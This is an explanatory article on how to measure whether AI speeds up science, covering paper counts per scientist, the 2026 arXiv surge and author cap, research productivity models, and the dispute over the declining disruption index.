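# Measuring whether AI speeds up science: output counts and discovery rates

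## What it means for research to speed up

Researchers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write code, search the literature, prove theorems, design molecules and draft papers. Many people who build or study these systems believe that science moves faster as a result, and some expect AI to speed up research on AI itself. Testing these claims requires measuring the pace of research. Possible measures include papers per scientist, patents, results that pass an independent check, the time from a question to its answer, and products that reach users.

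These numbers change at different rates. For *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined public records up to August 2026. It found a sharp rise in reports of software security flaws, a likely rise in mathematical results, and no clear change in how fast people improve algorithms. Even within one field, the answer depends on what is counted. Mathematicians posted 377 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July, but METR warns against reading that doubling as a doubling of discoveries.

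### From inputs to use

A research field takes in people, money and computing power. Its members run experiments, write code and work through proofs. Some of that activity leads to an output such as a paper or a patent. Some outputs contain a validated discovery, meaning a new result that has passed a test that doesn't rely on its author's word, such as a proof check, a replication or a laboratory measurement. A few validated discoveries are then used in later research, in products or in medicine.

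| Link in the chain | What happens there | Measures taken there |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | People, money and computing power go in | Research spending, number of researchers |
| Activity | Researchers run experiments and write code | Experiments run, hours per task, researcher uplift |
| Output | Papers, patents and software appear | Output counts |
| Validated discoveries | Results pass an independent test | Discovery rate |
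| Downstream use | Other people build on the results | Approved drugs, crop yields, chip density, economic productivity |

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises what one researcher achieves in a given time. An output count is the number of research products, regardless of their value. The discovery rate is the number of validated discoveries per unit of time, in a defined field or on a fixed list of problems.

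Some measures span several stages of research. The time from question to result covers the stages from activity to validation, and one slow step can delay everything after it. Citation scores measure how later papers use earlier ones. By one such score, the disruption index, the typical paper has reportedly become less disruptive over the decades. Research productivity is the progress made at a late stage divided by the effort put in at the start.

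How much a field speeds up depends on which output is counted. Suppose 100 researchers produce 200 papers, 20 validated results and 2 results in use in one year. After adopting AI, they produce 400 papers, 24 validated results and 2 results in use in a year. The field is then 2 times as fast measured by papers, 1.2 times as fast by validated results, and no faster by results in use. There are 4 more validated results for the 200 additional papers, or 2 per hundred, compared with 10 per hundred before. Someone choosing papers at random would now have to read about 17 on average for each validated result, up from 10.

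The three ratios are also not equally reliable. If validated results arrive independently at an average of 20 a year, the yearly count typically differs from 20 by four or five, so a count of 24 could be chance. The two results in use could easily have been none or four. Only the rise in papers is far too large to be chance, but of the three counts, papers are the least direct measure of what people want from research.

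### Jumps, slopes and compounding

People use the word "acceleration" for three different changes. Imagine a field that produces 20 validated results a year. The first change is a jump in level, in which an AI system clears a backlog of tractable problems and the field gets 50 results in one year. The pace then returns to what it was, but the stock of knowledge stays 30 results larger than it would have been. The second is a steeper slope, in which the field gets 24 results every year from then on. The third is compounding growth, in which new results make later research faster, so the yearly number grows by 20% a year, to 24, then about 29, then about 35.

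After one year, the jump has the highest total, at 50 results, while the steeper slope and compounding growth are indistinguishable at 24 each. After ten years, the totals are 230 for the jump, 240 for the steeper slope and about 620 for compounding growth, compared with 200 without AI. Strictly speaking, acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress above its earlier trend, so the jump doesn't count. A lasting rise from 20 to 24 results a year appears as a step on a chart of yearly counts and as a bend on a chart of running totals.

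Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they ask whether a law improved public health. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, describe the standard method: fit a line to the data from before the event, extend it past the event, and treat the extension as what would have happened otherwise. With time after the event counted from its date T₀, the model is

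Y = a + bT + cX + d(T − T₀)X

Here Y is the outcome, T is time, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The old trend is b, the jump is c, and the change in slope is d. The worked example is Italy's January 2005 ban on smoking in public places. Hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell 11% below the expected level, modelled as a jump with no change in slope. Modelling compounding growth requires a curve instead of the second line.

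Measuring any of these changes requires a baseline from before AI. A jump is the gap between the actual count and the count expected from the old trend. Measuring a change in slope requires enough years of earlier data to estimate the old slope reliably. The baseline matters even more for compounding, because many series were already compounding before AI. For example, a field whose papers grew by 10% a year before AI would double its output in a little over seven years without AI.

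AI also fits the method less well than a smoking ban does because it arrived gradually. METR chose January 2026 as the date to check for a slope break, where a trend line becomes steeper or flatter. But the pace had already picked up in 2024 in METR's rough reconstruction of when people solved the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and METR has no good explanation for that. The apparent size of the 2026 rise so depends on whether the baseline stops before 2024.

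It is also hard to build a baseline afterwards by asking people to work without AI. METR (2026) tried this with software developers in an experiment that began in August 2025. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR thinks their absence probably lowers its estimate of AI's benefit.

Even a decent baseline may not show whether progress sped up once or keeps accelerating. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of what AI models can do. On three of the four, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The reasoning models showed both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But several upward-bending curves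 also fit well on each measure, so the evidence for straight lines over compounding growth is weak.

### Research productivity

Whether gains compound depends on how quickly a field's problems get harder as the field advances. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, gave the best-known measure of this:

research productivity = growth rate of the outcome ÷ effective researchers

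The outcome may be chip density, crop yield or years of life saved. The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by a scientist's wage. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence that Clancy wrote for the OECD, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research when scientists earn $20,000. That industry has 1,000 effective researchers, however much of the money goes on equipment.

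That definition matters once laboratories buy AI. If the invented field spends as much on AI as 20 more scientists would earn, it has 120 effective researchers producing its 24 validated results. If validated results are the measure of progress, the field still gets the same progress per unit of spending, so its research productivity is unchanged even though each scientist achieves more.

In the central case, Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a growth rate of some 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. The magazine Asterisk puts the average fall at 7% a year between 1971 and 2014. The baseline for measuring AI's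 effect in such a field is therefore declining productivity, and a tool that made chip researchers about 7% more productive every year would only offset the decline.

Most of the dispute over the measure concerns its use of percentages. Clancy notes that between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields climbed from about 100 bushels towards 150, that yearly gain shrank from 1.5% to 1.0%. Research productivity therefore fell by a third when measured by percentage growth but did not fall when measured in bushels. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes the same argument about chips. After 25 doublings, chips are some 32 million times as dense as at the start, so one more doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did, and it would be strange if that took no extra work.

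The measure uses percentages because, in the theory of economic growth, steady growth in income per head requires steady percentage growth in technology. It is the right measure of how much research effort it takes to keep an exponential trend going. It is a weaker guide to whether ideas themselves have become scarce. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this by granting that a title about exponential growth would in some ways have been more accurate for their paper, as Alston and Pardey (2022) point out in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* Anyone claiming that AI has raised research productivity therefore has to state the unit of measurement.

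Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the same estimates to work out when advances from automated research would compound. In their model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to L^λ ÷ A^β, where A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ reflects how much the field gains from extra researchers working in parallel. If machines can do the research, the research workforce expands with the economy, and therefore with A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β) × L^λ. Each advance then speeds up the next if λ exceeds β, but if λ is smaller than β, automation brings a surge in growth that fades unless the population keeps growing.

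Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/β at about one third for the economy as a whole, which implies a surge rather than compounding growth. For semiconductors the ratio is near 5, if chip research owed little to advances elsewhere. It is that high because chip density grew about five times as fast as the research workforce, even though research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity can therefore fall for decades in a field where automated research would still compound.

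### Four tests for a measure

Any measure of the pace of research raises questions about whether it is valid, how much it lags, how easily people can inflate it, and whether it stays comparable over time.

A valid measure rises when research makes more progress and otherwise does not change. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American firms for 45 years and used patents instead of growth as the outcome. Patents per unit of research input rose, but firms' growth declined after controlling for their patents. So a fall in research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, may arise anywhere between the laboratory and the market. Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers do not buy. Yields stagnate even though the plant breeders succeeded, so crop yields are a doubtful measure of discovery, though a valid measure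 of use.

Delay is the time between a change in research and a change in the number used to measure it. Alston and Pardey object that Bloom and colleagues divide this year's growth by this year's researchers, while the leading models of farm research spread its effects over 35 or 50 years, with many years before the peak. If other fields have similar delays, most of the downstream use recorded in 2026 comes from work done before AI, and the invented field's flat count of 2 results in use is not yet evidence that AI failed to help. Even software security has delays. Figures from the firm VulnCheck, which METR quotes, show that the number of newly catalogued vulnerabilities grew 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers had exploited grew only 10%. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so the gap may close.

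A measure is easier to inflate when it takes less work to raise the number without finding anything more. Splitting one paper into two takes little work, and even less when AI does the writing. Finding security flaws takes more, though trivial ones can pad that count too. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. The number of more serious flaws rose from 2 to 14, and the low-severity share fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36, so the increase was not just in trivial flaws. On their own, the 15 credited to AI could look like padding, since 12 were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Few counts of papers can be checked with a similar breakdown.

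To compare the speed of research before and after AI, we need a unit that means the same thing in both periods. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn about changes in how people record data, and their own example includes such a change. Italian hospitals had been phasing in a new test for heart damage since 2000, which could alter the number of recorded coronary events even if the number of heart attacks stayed the same. Progress on the chess program Stockfish is measured in a nearly constant unit. A third party plays every development version 20,000 times against the same old version on the same machine, so a rating point gained in 2026 means the same as one gained in 2013. The program has gained about 50 points a year, with no sign of acceleration.

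Few sciences have a single number that measures progress. METR observes that where one exists, it is generally for a problem whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI notes that such problems are also natural targets for training AI models. The fields with the best measures may therefore be unusually well suited to AI, so a speed-up there is weak evidence of one in the rest of science.

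## Papers per scientist

Papers per scientist is probably the measure people cite most often when they argue that AI speeds up research. Public databases make it easy to compute for almost any field. Studies of AI's effect on it have found everything from no change to a tripling, and much of that spread comes from how researchers counted papers and which scientists they compared.

### How the count is made

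Some studies count journal papers, and others count preprints, which are manuscripts that authors post online without waiting for peer review. Journal papers often appear long after the work, and journals can publish only a limited number of papers in the short run, so a rise in writing may lead to more rejections instead of more papers. Preprint counts respond much faster to a rise in writing. The largest preprint server, arXiv, had received 2,980,812 submissions by 12 March 2026, according to its page *Monthly Submissions* (2026). But a preprint count also rises when more researchers in a field start posting preprints, even if they write no more than before.

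Using the wrong date can also distort the counts. arXiv records both when a paper first appeared and when it was last revised. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, an economist who blogs as paulgp, warns that it is easy to use the revision date by mistake. Papers from 2021 that were revised in 2026 then count towards 2026, which creates a false surge in recent months.

A paper with several authors can count as one whole paper for each of them (full credit) or be split equally among them (divided credit), so that each of four authors gets a quarter. Suppose ten researchers together write ten papers a year, always in pairs. The table shows how both counts change if the researchers switch to teams of four, and if they stay in pairs but write 50% more papers.

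| | At the start | Larger teams | Faster work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Papers per researcher, full credit | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Papers per researcher, divided credit | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Larger teams double the full count without a single additional paper, and the full count even ranks that case above the one in which people really did write more. In general:

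papers per author (full credit) = papers per author (divided credit) × average number of authors per paper

The result also depends on which authors are counted. Many studies average over "active" authors, meaning those with at least one paper in the period. If ten people each write one solo paper every two years, about five are active in any year, with one paper each. If all ten double their pace, all ten are active each year, and the average is still one paper although total output has doubled. Following a fixed group avoids this problem and keeps newcomers from changing the mix. But people in a fixed group advance in their careers. Those who were students at the start may run laboratories a few years later and be listed as authors on their own students' papers, which raises their full count with or without AI.

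### Scientists who use AI and scientists who don't

The largest comparison is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics because most papers that develop AI methods belong to those fields.

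To find papers that used AI, Hao and colleagues trained a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, on titles and abstracts. Papers from AI journals and conferences served as positive examples, and a random sample of other papers as negative ones. The classifier marked 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI. On 1,320 papers that experts had labelled, it reached an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. F1 combines the share of marked papers that really use AI with the share of AI papers that the classifier finds. At a rate of 0.75%, a random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten AI papers, so either the test sample over-represented them or the score is based on very few cases.

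"Using AI" here mostly means analysing data with it. The most common methods include support vector machines, principal component analysis and neural networks for images, and most of the study period was before chatbots. Hao and colleagues found the same patterns in the 4.8 million papers published since 2023, but their headline numbers mainly reflect the use of older tools.

On average, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. In physics, Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reports 183 citations a year for scientists who used AI and 51 for those who didn't. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years sooner, after 7.33 years instead of 8.70. The AI papers had 1.33 fewer authors on average, so larger teams don't explain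 the higher paper counts.

A scientist who takes up AI will not necessarily publish three times as much. People with more money, more students or more ambition may both publish more and try new tools sooner. Hao and colleagues also sort scientists by whether they have published an AI paper, which biases the comparison because someone with many papers has had more chances to publish one that uses AI. Suppose AI had no effect on output, every paper had a 0.75% chance of using it, and half of all scientists wrote 2 papers over a career while the other half wrote 40. About 1.5% of those with 2 papers and 26% of those with 40 would have at least one AI paper. The "AI scientists" would then average 38 papers and everyone else 18, so AI would appear to double output even though it had no effect.

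In a supplementary analysis, Hao and colleagues tried to account for selection by comparing 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers a year and receiving 24.45% more citations. This advantage in papers is far smaller than a tripling. Even 9.61% could be too high, because the comparison group excluded anyone who later used AI, and more prolific scientists had more chances to publish an AI paper and be excluded. Hao and colleagues argue that AI itself contributes to the advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot fully identify a causal link.

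Their findings on topics are about the literature as a whole. They used a language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field, measured the distance from each sample's centre to its most distant paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. This distance depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, but AI papers were also more concentrated by a second measure, which was how evenly papers spread over topics.

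Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same original paper cite one another. Ten such papers form 45 pairs, and the measure is the share of pairs in which one paper cites the other. This share was 22% lower when the original paper used AI. For example, if 9 of the 45 pairs were linked when the original paper didn't use AI, about 7 would be linked when it did. They call this pattern "lonely crowds" because many researchers gather around a popular paper but take little notice of one another, which makes overlapping work more likely.

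They conclude that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that science covers, but their measurement doesn't establish this. A sample of AI papers covers a narrower range of topics than an equal sample of other papers, but adding narrow papers to the literature doesn't remove any of the broad ones. Science as a whole narrows only if researchers leave some topics for others. There is indirect evidence that this could happen, since AI use is more common in topics whose papers often mention data, and this correlation rose from 0.24 in the machine-learning era to 0.43 in the era of large models. Topics with little data may therefore lose researchers.

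### Before and after a scientist adopts AI

A better comparison follows the same people over time. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues did this for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, a server for social science, law and the humanities. They excluded papers in the core AI fields so that the boom in AI research wouldn't affect the result.

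Kusumegi and colleagues used word frequencies to detect LLM use. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts written before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. A later abstract counts as LLM-assisted if its mix of words is similar enough to that of the rewritten versions, and an author counts as an "adopter" from their first such paper onward. The researchers then compared the change in each adopter's output with the change among similar authors who hadn't adopted.

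Adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The increases were larger for authors who probably aren't native English speakers, which the researchers estimated from names and institutions. For authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, output rose by 43.0% on arXiv, 89.3% on bioRxiv and 88.9% on SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN.

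LLMs also changed the relationship between a paper's writing and its quality. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of each text by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Complex prose used to take effort and some command of the subject, so editors could use it as a rough filter, but an LLM can produce it for any manuscript, including a weak one.

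The study has substantial caveats, most of which Kusumegi and colleagues state. The detector is applied only to abstracts, cannot identify which co-author used the LLM, and probably misses authors who heavily edit the LLM's text. Authors also choose whether to adopt LLMs, and they may do so when they are about to write more anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have identified a causal effect.

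The timing problem may be worse than that list suggests. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, points out that an author with several papers in a month gives the detector several chances to mark one, so the date of "adoption" tends to fall in a productive stretch. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes simulations and placebo tests that produced similar increases even when LLMs had no effect. But the original results also show larger gains for people who find English harder to write, and bad timing alone would not obviously produce that difference unless their output was already growing faster. Some of the gain is therefore probably real, but the percentages are not a reliable measure of its size.

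Other studies find smaller or less consistent gains. The same review cites a study of matched authors in the social and behavioural sciences by Filimonovic and colleagues, in which adopters' output was 15% higher in 2023 and 36% higher in 2024. They too inferred adoption from the text. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) looked at American research grants. At the National Institutes of Health, grants with more signs of LLM use led to more papers, but mostly not to highly cited ones. It found no detectable relationship at the National Science Foundation. The grants began in 2023 and 2024, so these results cover only the first year or two of papers.

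### Why the totals hardly moved before 2026

In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) checked in June 2026 whether the total number of papers had jumped, as one might expect if individual scientists were writing a third more. The study used arXiv's records for the previous 20 years and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of papers in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but growth in most other fields had picked up only a little, and only recently.

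Brand's results per author depend on how credit is shared. Among people who had posted to arXiv before 2020, the number of papers carrying each person's name rose steeply. When credit was divided among co-authors, the number per person was lower and roughly flat. The rise came mostly from each paper having more names on it, which is the case described in the "larger teams" column of the table above. Newer authors showed no clear trend, which is odd if younger researchers are the keenest users of AI.

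Scientists could also have put more into each paper without writing more papers. Brand counted theorems and other formal results in theoretical papers and found no change, either per paper or per 10,000 words. Brand then had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs for errors. An AI reviewer makes mistakes, but that matters less than usual here because the relevant errors are those an AI model can catch. If authors had been checking their proofs with AI before posting them, such errors should have become rarer. In 2025 they were, if anything, more common, and they included algebra mistakes that would have been easy to fix.

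Goldsmith-Pinkham reports similar figures. Between 2022–2024 and 2024–2026, the yearly growth of new arXiv papers rose from 14% to 19% in economics and from 9% to 14% in statistics, but stayed at 18% in machine learning. Contaldi found that submissions with no link to computer science grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's long-run rate, so nearly three years of chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers outside computer science.

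These totals don't rule out a real gain for individual authors. Suppose 15% of a field's authors adopt AI over 18 months, and each really does write 36% more papers. If adopters and other authors start with equal output, the total rises by only 5.4%, which adds 3.6 percentage points a year to growth. arXiv's yearly growth averaged 10% between 1997 and 2022, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so an effect of that size could easily be mistaken for normal variation.

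Counting a paper in full for each of its authors widens the gap further. One additional paper with four authors adds one to the total but also adds one to each author's count, so four people appear to have gained. In journals with a fixed number of slots, adopters can publish more only if other authors publish less, and the total doesn't rise. Where selection has inflated the per-author figure, the real gap is smaller. The evidence up to 2025 is consistent with a modest real gain among a minority of authors, but also with almost no gain.

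### The surge of 2026

Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Contaldi directed an AI agent to fit a trend to the monthly totals since 2010 and look for dates when growth changed. The analysis found two. The first was in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and Contaldi traced it to the growth of AI research within computer science. The second was between December 2025 and February 2026, just after the release of several new models that could work through long tasks with little supervision. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions with no link to computer science were 17% above their earlier trend.

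The rise was largest where research consists mainly of reasoning and writing. In theoretical particle physics, growth in the January–September totals went from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026. In experimental particle physics, where researchers share conferences and funding with the theorists, growth fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. Mathematics had the largest rise, even though the one available survey found that mathematicians were the slowest to adopt a popular AI coding agent. This counts against the simple explanation that the fields that adopt the most AI gain the most papers.

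Mathematics papers without a computer-science listing rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Contaldi attributes two-thirds of this growth to an increase in distinct authors. If that share is exact, there were about 1.6 times as many authors, and papers per author rose by roughly 28% with divided credit but only 14% with full credit. The two counts differ because teams shrank from 2.33 authors per paper to 2.09, and the number of solo papers rose by 70%. Full credit therefore understates the gain here, whereas it exaggerated the gain in Brand's data. The additional authors may not all be newcomers, because a mathematician who posts every six months instead of every twelve appears in twice as many months.

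The size of the surge depends on the baseline. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 47,127 entries on arXiv's mathematics list from January to August 2026, including papers whose main field is something else. That was 33.5% more than a year earlier. It was 36.8% above a trend running from 2018 to November 2022, and 62.1% above one that starts in 2020 instead. They preferred to compare mathematics with a weighted mix of other arXiv fields that had tracked it closely until the end of 2025. Mathematics was 11.9% above that mix. The other fields were surging too, so the 11.9% covers only the part of the rise specific to mathematics.

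People disagree about whether a few authors or many are writing the additional papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending in many low-quality papers and taking up much of the moderators' time. arXiv also reported more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several papers. Contaldi's figures for mathematics, by contrast, show a broad rise. Nee and colleagues found growth in 29 of the 30 main subfields of mathematics, but also found that the share of authors with ten or more submissions in eight months rose from 0.21% to 0.49%. Dietterich and Contaldi may also be describing different manuscripts, because Contaldi's records cover only papers that arXiv made public, while moderators also spend time on papers they reject.

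On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv still received 42,152 submissions in October, a record and 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may have had some effect, since October might have brought even more papers without it. Most authors were never near the limit, and as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) notes, it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

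The cap makes arXiv's totals harder to compare with earlier ones. Avasthi (2026), who opposes it, argues that the number of papers entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have instead of how much science people are doing. That is an overstatement while totals are still reaching record highs, but the cap could distort counts per author. Someone with four solo papers ready in November can post two and hold the others until December. They could also add a co-author who submits the other two, which would raise the full count without any additional research.

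## Disruption and novelty scores

Counting papers doesn't show whether any of them changed the course of a field, so people who study science have built scores meant to separate papers that take a field in a new direction from papers that add to what it already has. Disruption scores depend on how later papers cite a paper, while novelty scores depend mainly on the sources it combines or the phrases it introduces.

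### How the disruption index works

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017 to study patents, and other researchers soon applied it to papers. For a given paper, called the focal paper, the calculation takes every later paper that cites either the focal paper or something in its reference list:

disruption index = (n_f − n_b) ÷ (n_f + n_b + n_r)

- n_f is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references.
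- n_b is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- n_r is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

The disruption score runs from −1 to 1 and is based on the idea that when a paper replaces earlier work, later authors stop citing that work. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA cited a rival model that Pauling and Corey had published earlier that year and that turned out to be wrong. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that 6,311 papers cite Watson and Crick and only 118 cite Pauling and Corey, and it gives Watson and Crick's paper a score of 0.96. A paper that later authors cite together with its sources gets a negative score, and researchers call it "consolidating".

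Suppose that of 20 later papers, 10 cite only the focal paper, 5 cite both it and its references, and 5 cite only its references. The score is (10 − 5) ÷ 20, or 0.25. If reference lists in the field grow longer, and four of the first 10 papers also cite one of the focal paper's references, the groups become 6, 9 and 5, and the score falls to −0.15. The focal paper now counts as mildly consolidating instead of mildly disruptive, though neither its content nor researchers' opinion of it has changed.

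Longer reference lists also bring in more papers that cite the older works without citing the focal paper. If their number, n_r, then rises from 5 to 25, the score becomes −3 ÷ 40, or −0.075. These papers appear only in the denominator, so adding more moves any score towards zero.

### A falling average and a steady count

Park, Leahey and Funk published the best-known result from the index in *Nature* in 2023. They scored tens of millions of papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the five years after publication. In the physical sciences, the average score dropped from 0.36 for papers from 1945 to about 0 for papers from 2010. In the social sciences, it dropped from 0.52 to 0.04.

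Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, summarise the conclusion as science steadily losing its capacity for ground-breaking ideas. But Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. Li and colleagues found the same in another database, where the number of papers scoring above 0.3 barely changed between 1965 and 2020 while the total grew rapidly.

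These two findings are compatible because the average depends on how many ordinary papers there are. In the table, every highly disruptive paper scores 0.6 and every other paper scores 0.

| | At the start | More ordinary papers | More of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Highly disruptive papers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average score | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

If a field publishes four times as many papers but the same number of breakthroughs, and the additional papers score 0, its average score falls by three-quarters. Even if breakthroughs double, the average still halves. This matters because AI seems to be increasing the number of papers. Monthly mathematics papers on arXiv roughly doubled in the year to September 2026. If the additional papers all eventually score 0, the average for mathematics will be about half what it would have been without them, even if they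 displaced nothing of value.

A diluted average may mean that a field needs more papers and more people for each breakthrough, which would make its research less productive. But the speed of progress depends on the number of breakthroughs a year, which can stay stable or even rise while the average falls.

The steady count isn't fully reliable either, because it applies a fixed cut-off to a scale that may have shifted. If longer reference lists have pushed scores down, some recent papers miss the 0.3 cut-off but would have passed it in 1970, and the steady count hides a rise. Gaps in old records could also hide a rise by inflating the early counts.

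### Papers with missing references

When a database lists no references for a paper, n_b and n_r are both zero and the formula reduces to n_f ÷ n_f, so a paper with even one citation gets the highest possible score, 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that 972,161 of the 22.5 million papers in Park and colleagues' main dataset scored exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped these papers from the published histograms, but they still counted towards the averages.

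The main dataset came from Web of Science, a commercial database, so Holst and colleagues did much of their checking in SciSciNet, an open one. There, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no recorded references. They looked up a random sample of 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have reference lists. Records with missing references became rarer over the decades, which would lower the average score even if science hadn't changed. Excluding scores of 1 almost eliminated the decline for papers and substantially reduced it for patents. Holst and colleagues concluded that the falling scores reflect improving records instead of declining disruption.

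Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that SciSciNet is a poor substitute. About 20% of the records they could match to another database weren't research. They included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and some children's books, which don't normally cite anything. The share of such material fell from 40% to 8% between 1945 and 2010, which could explain why records without references became rarer. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

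Park and colleagues then repeated the analysis with their critics' methods. Using SciSciNet's scores, which leave out papers without references, they found that the average paper's rank fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also ran the critics' regression, which treats papers without references separately, on the original data. The score still fell by 0.082, close to the gap between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

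A decline remains, but it is much smaller than the one that made the news. The fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter of the original drop in the physical sciences, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the regression also adjusts for other changes. Percentiles also make small differences look large because most scores lie very close to zero. In Li and colleagues' data, a score of just over 0.02 puts a paper in the top 5%.

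The critique and the reply appeared in *Nature* on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics had softened their title. The 2024 title called the artefacts "hidden drivers" of the decline, while the published title, as given in Park, Leahey and Funk's reply (2026), says only that they "can partially drive" it. Curry and Waltman see the dispute as an argument for open data. Licensing restrictions had kept Park and colleagues from releasing the records for individual papers, so outsiders could not simply rerun the original analysis.

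### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, a change in citing habits can lower the score, as in the worked example. A referee of the 2023 paper had already doubted whether scores from different decades can be compared, according to its *Peer Review File*. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) argued in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* that they can't, because reference lists have grown much longer and authors increasingly cite their own earlier work.

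The effect can be large. Suppose each paper that cites the focal paper has a 5% chance of also citing any given one of the focal paper's references, independently of the others. If the focal paper has 10 references, about 60% of the papers citing it will cite none of them (0.95 to the power of 10), compared with about 21% if it has 30. Leaving n_r aside, the score falls from 0.20 to −0.57.

Petersen and colleagues followed this up in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). They used the journal *PNAS* as a natural experiment because, between 2011 and 2015, it published both standard articles and longer online-only ones that differed little except in the length of their reference lists. They also analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and found that, after adjusting for such biases, the trend over time was "at the level of noise".

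In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Park, Leahey and Funk, object that this period begins after the steepest part of the decline. They also object that the analysis left out papers with fewer than 10 references and those with more than 1,000 citations, which may have removed some of the most disruptive work. Both objections are fair as a defence of the finding that disruption has declined over the long run. But the recent trend matters more for measuring AI's effect than the trend from 1945 to 1990, because the recent trend is the baseline.

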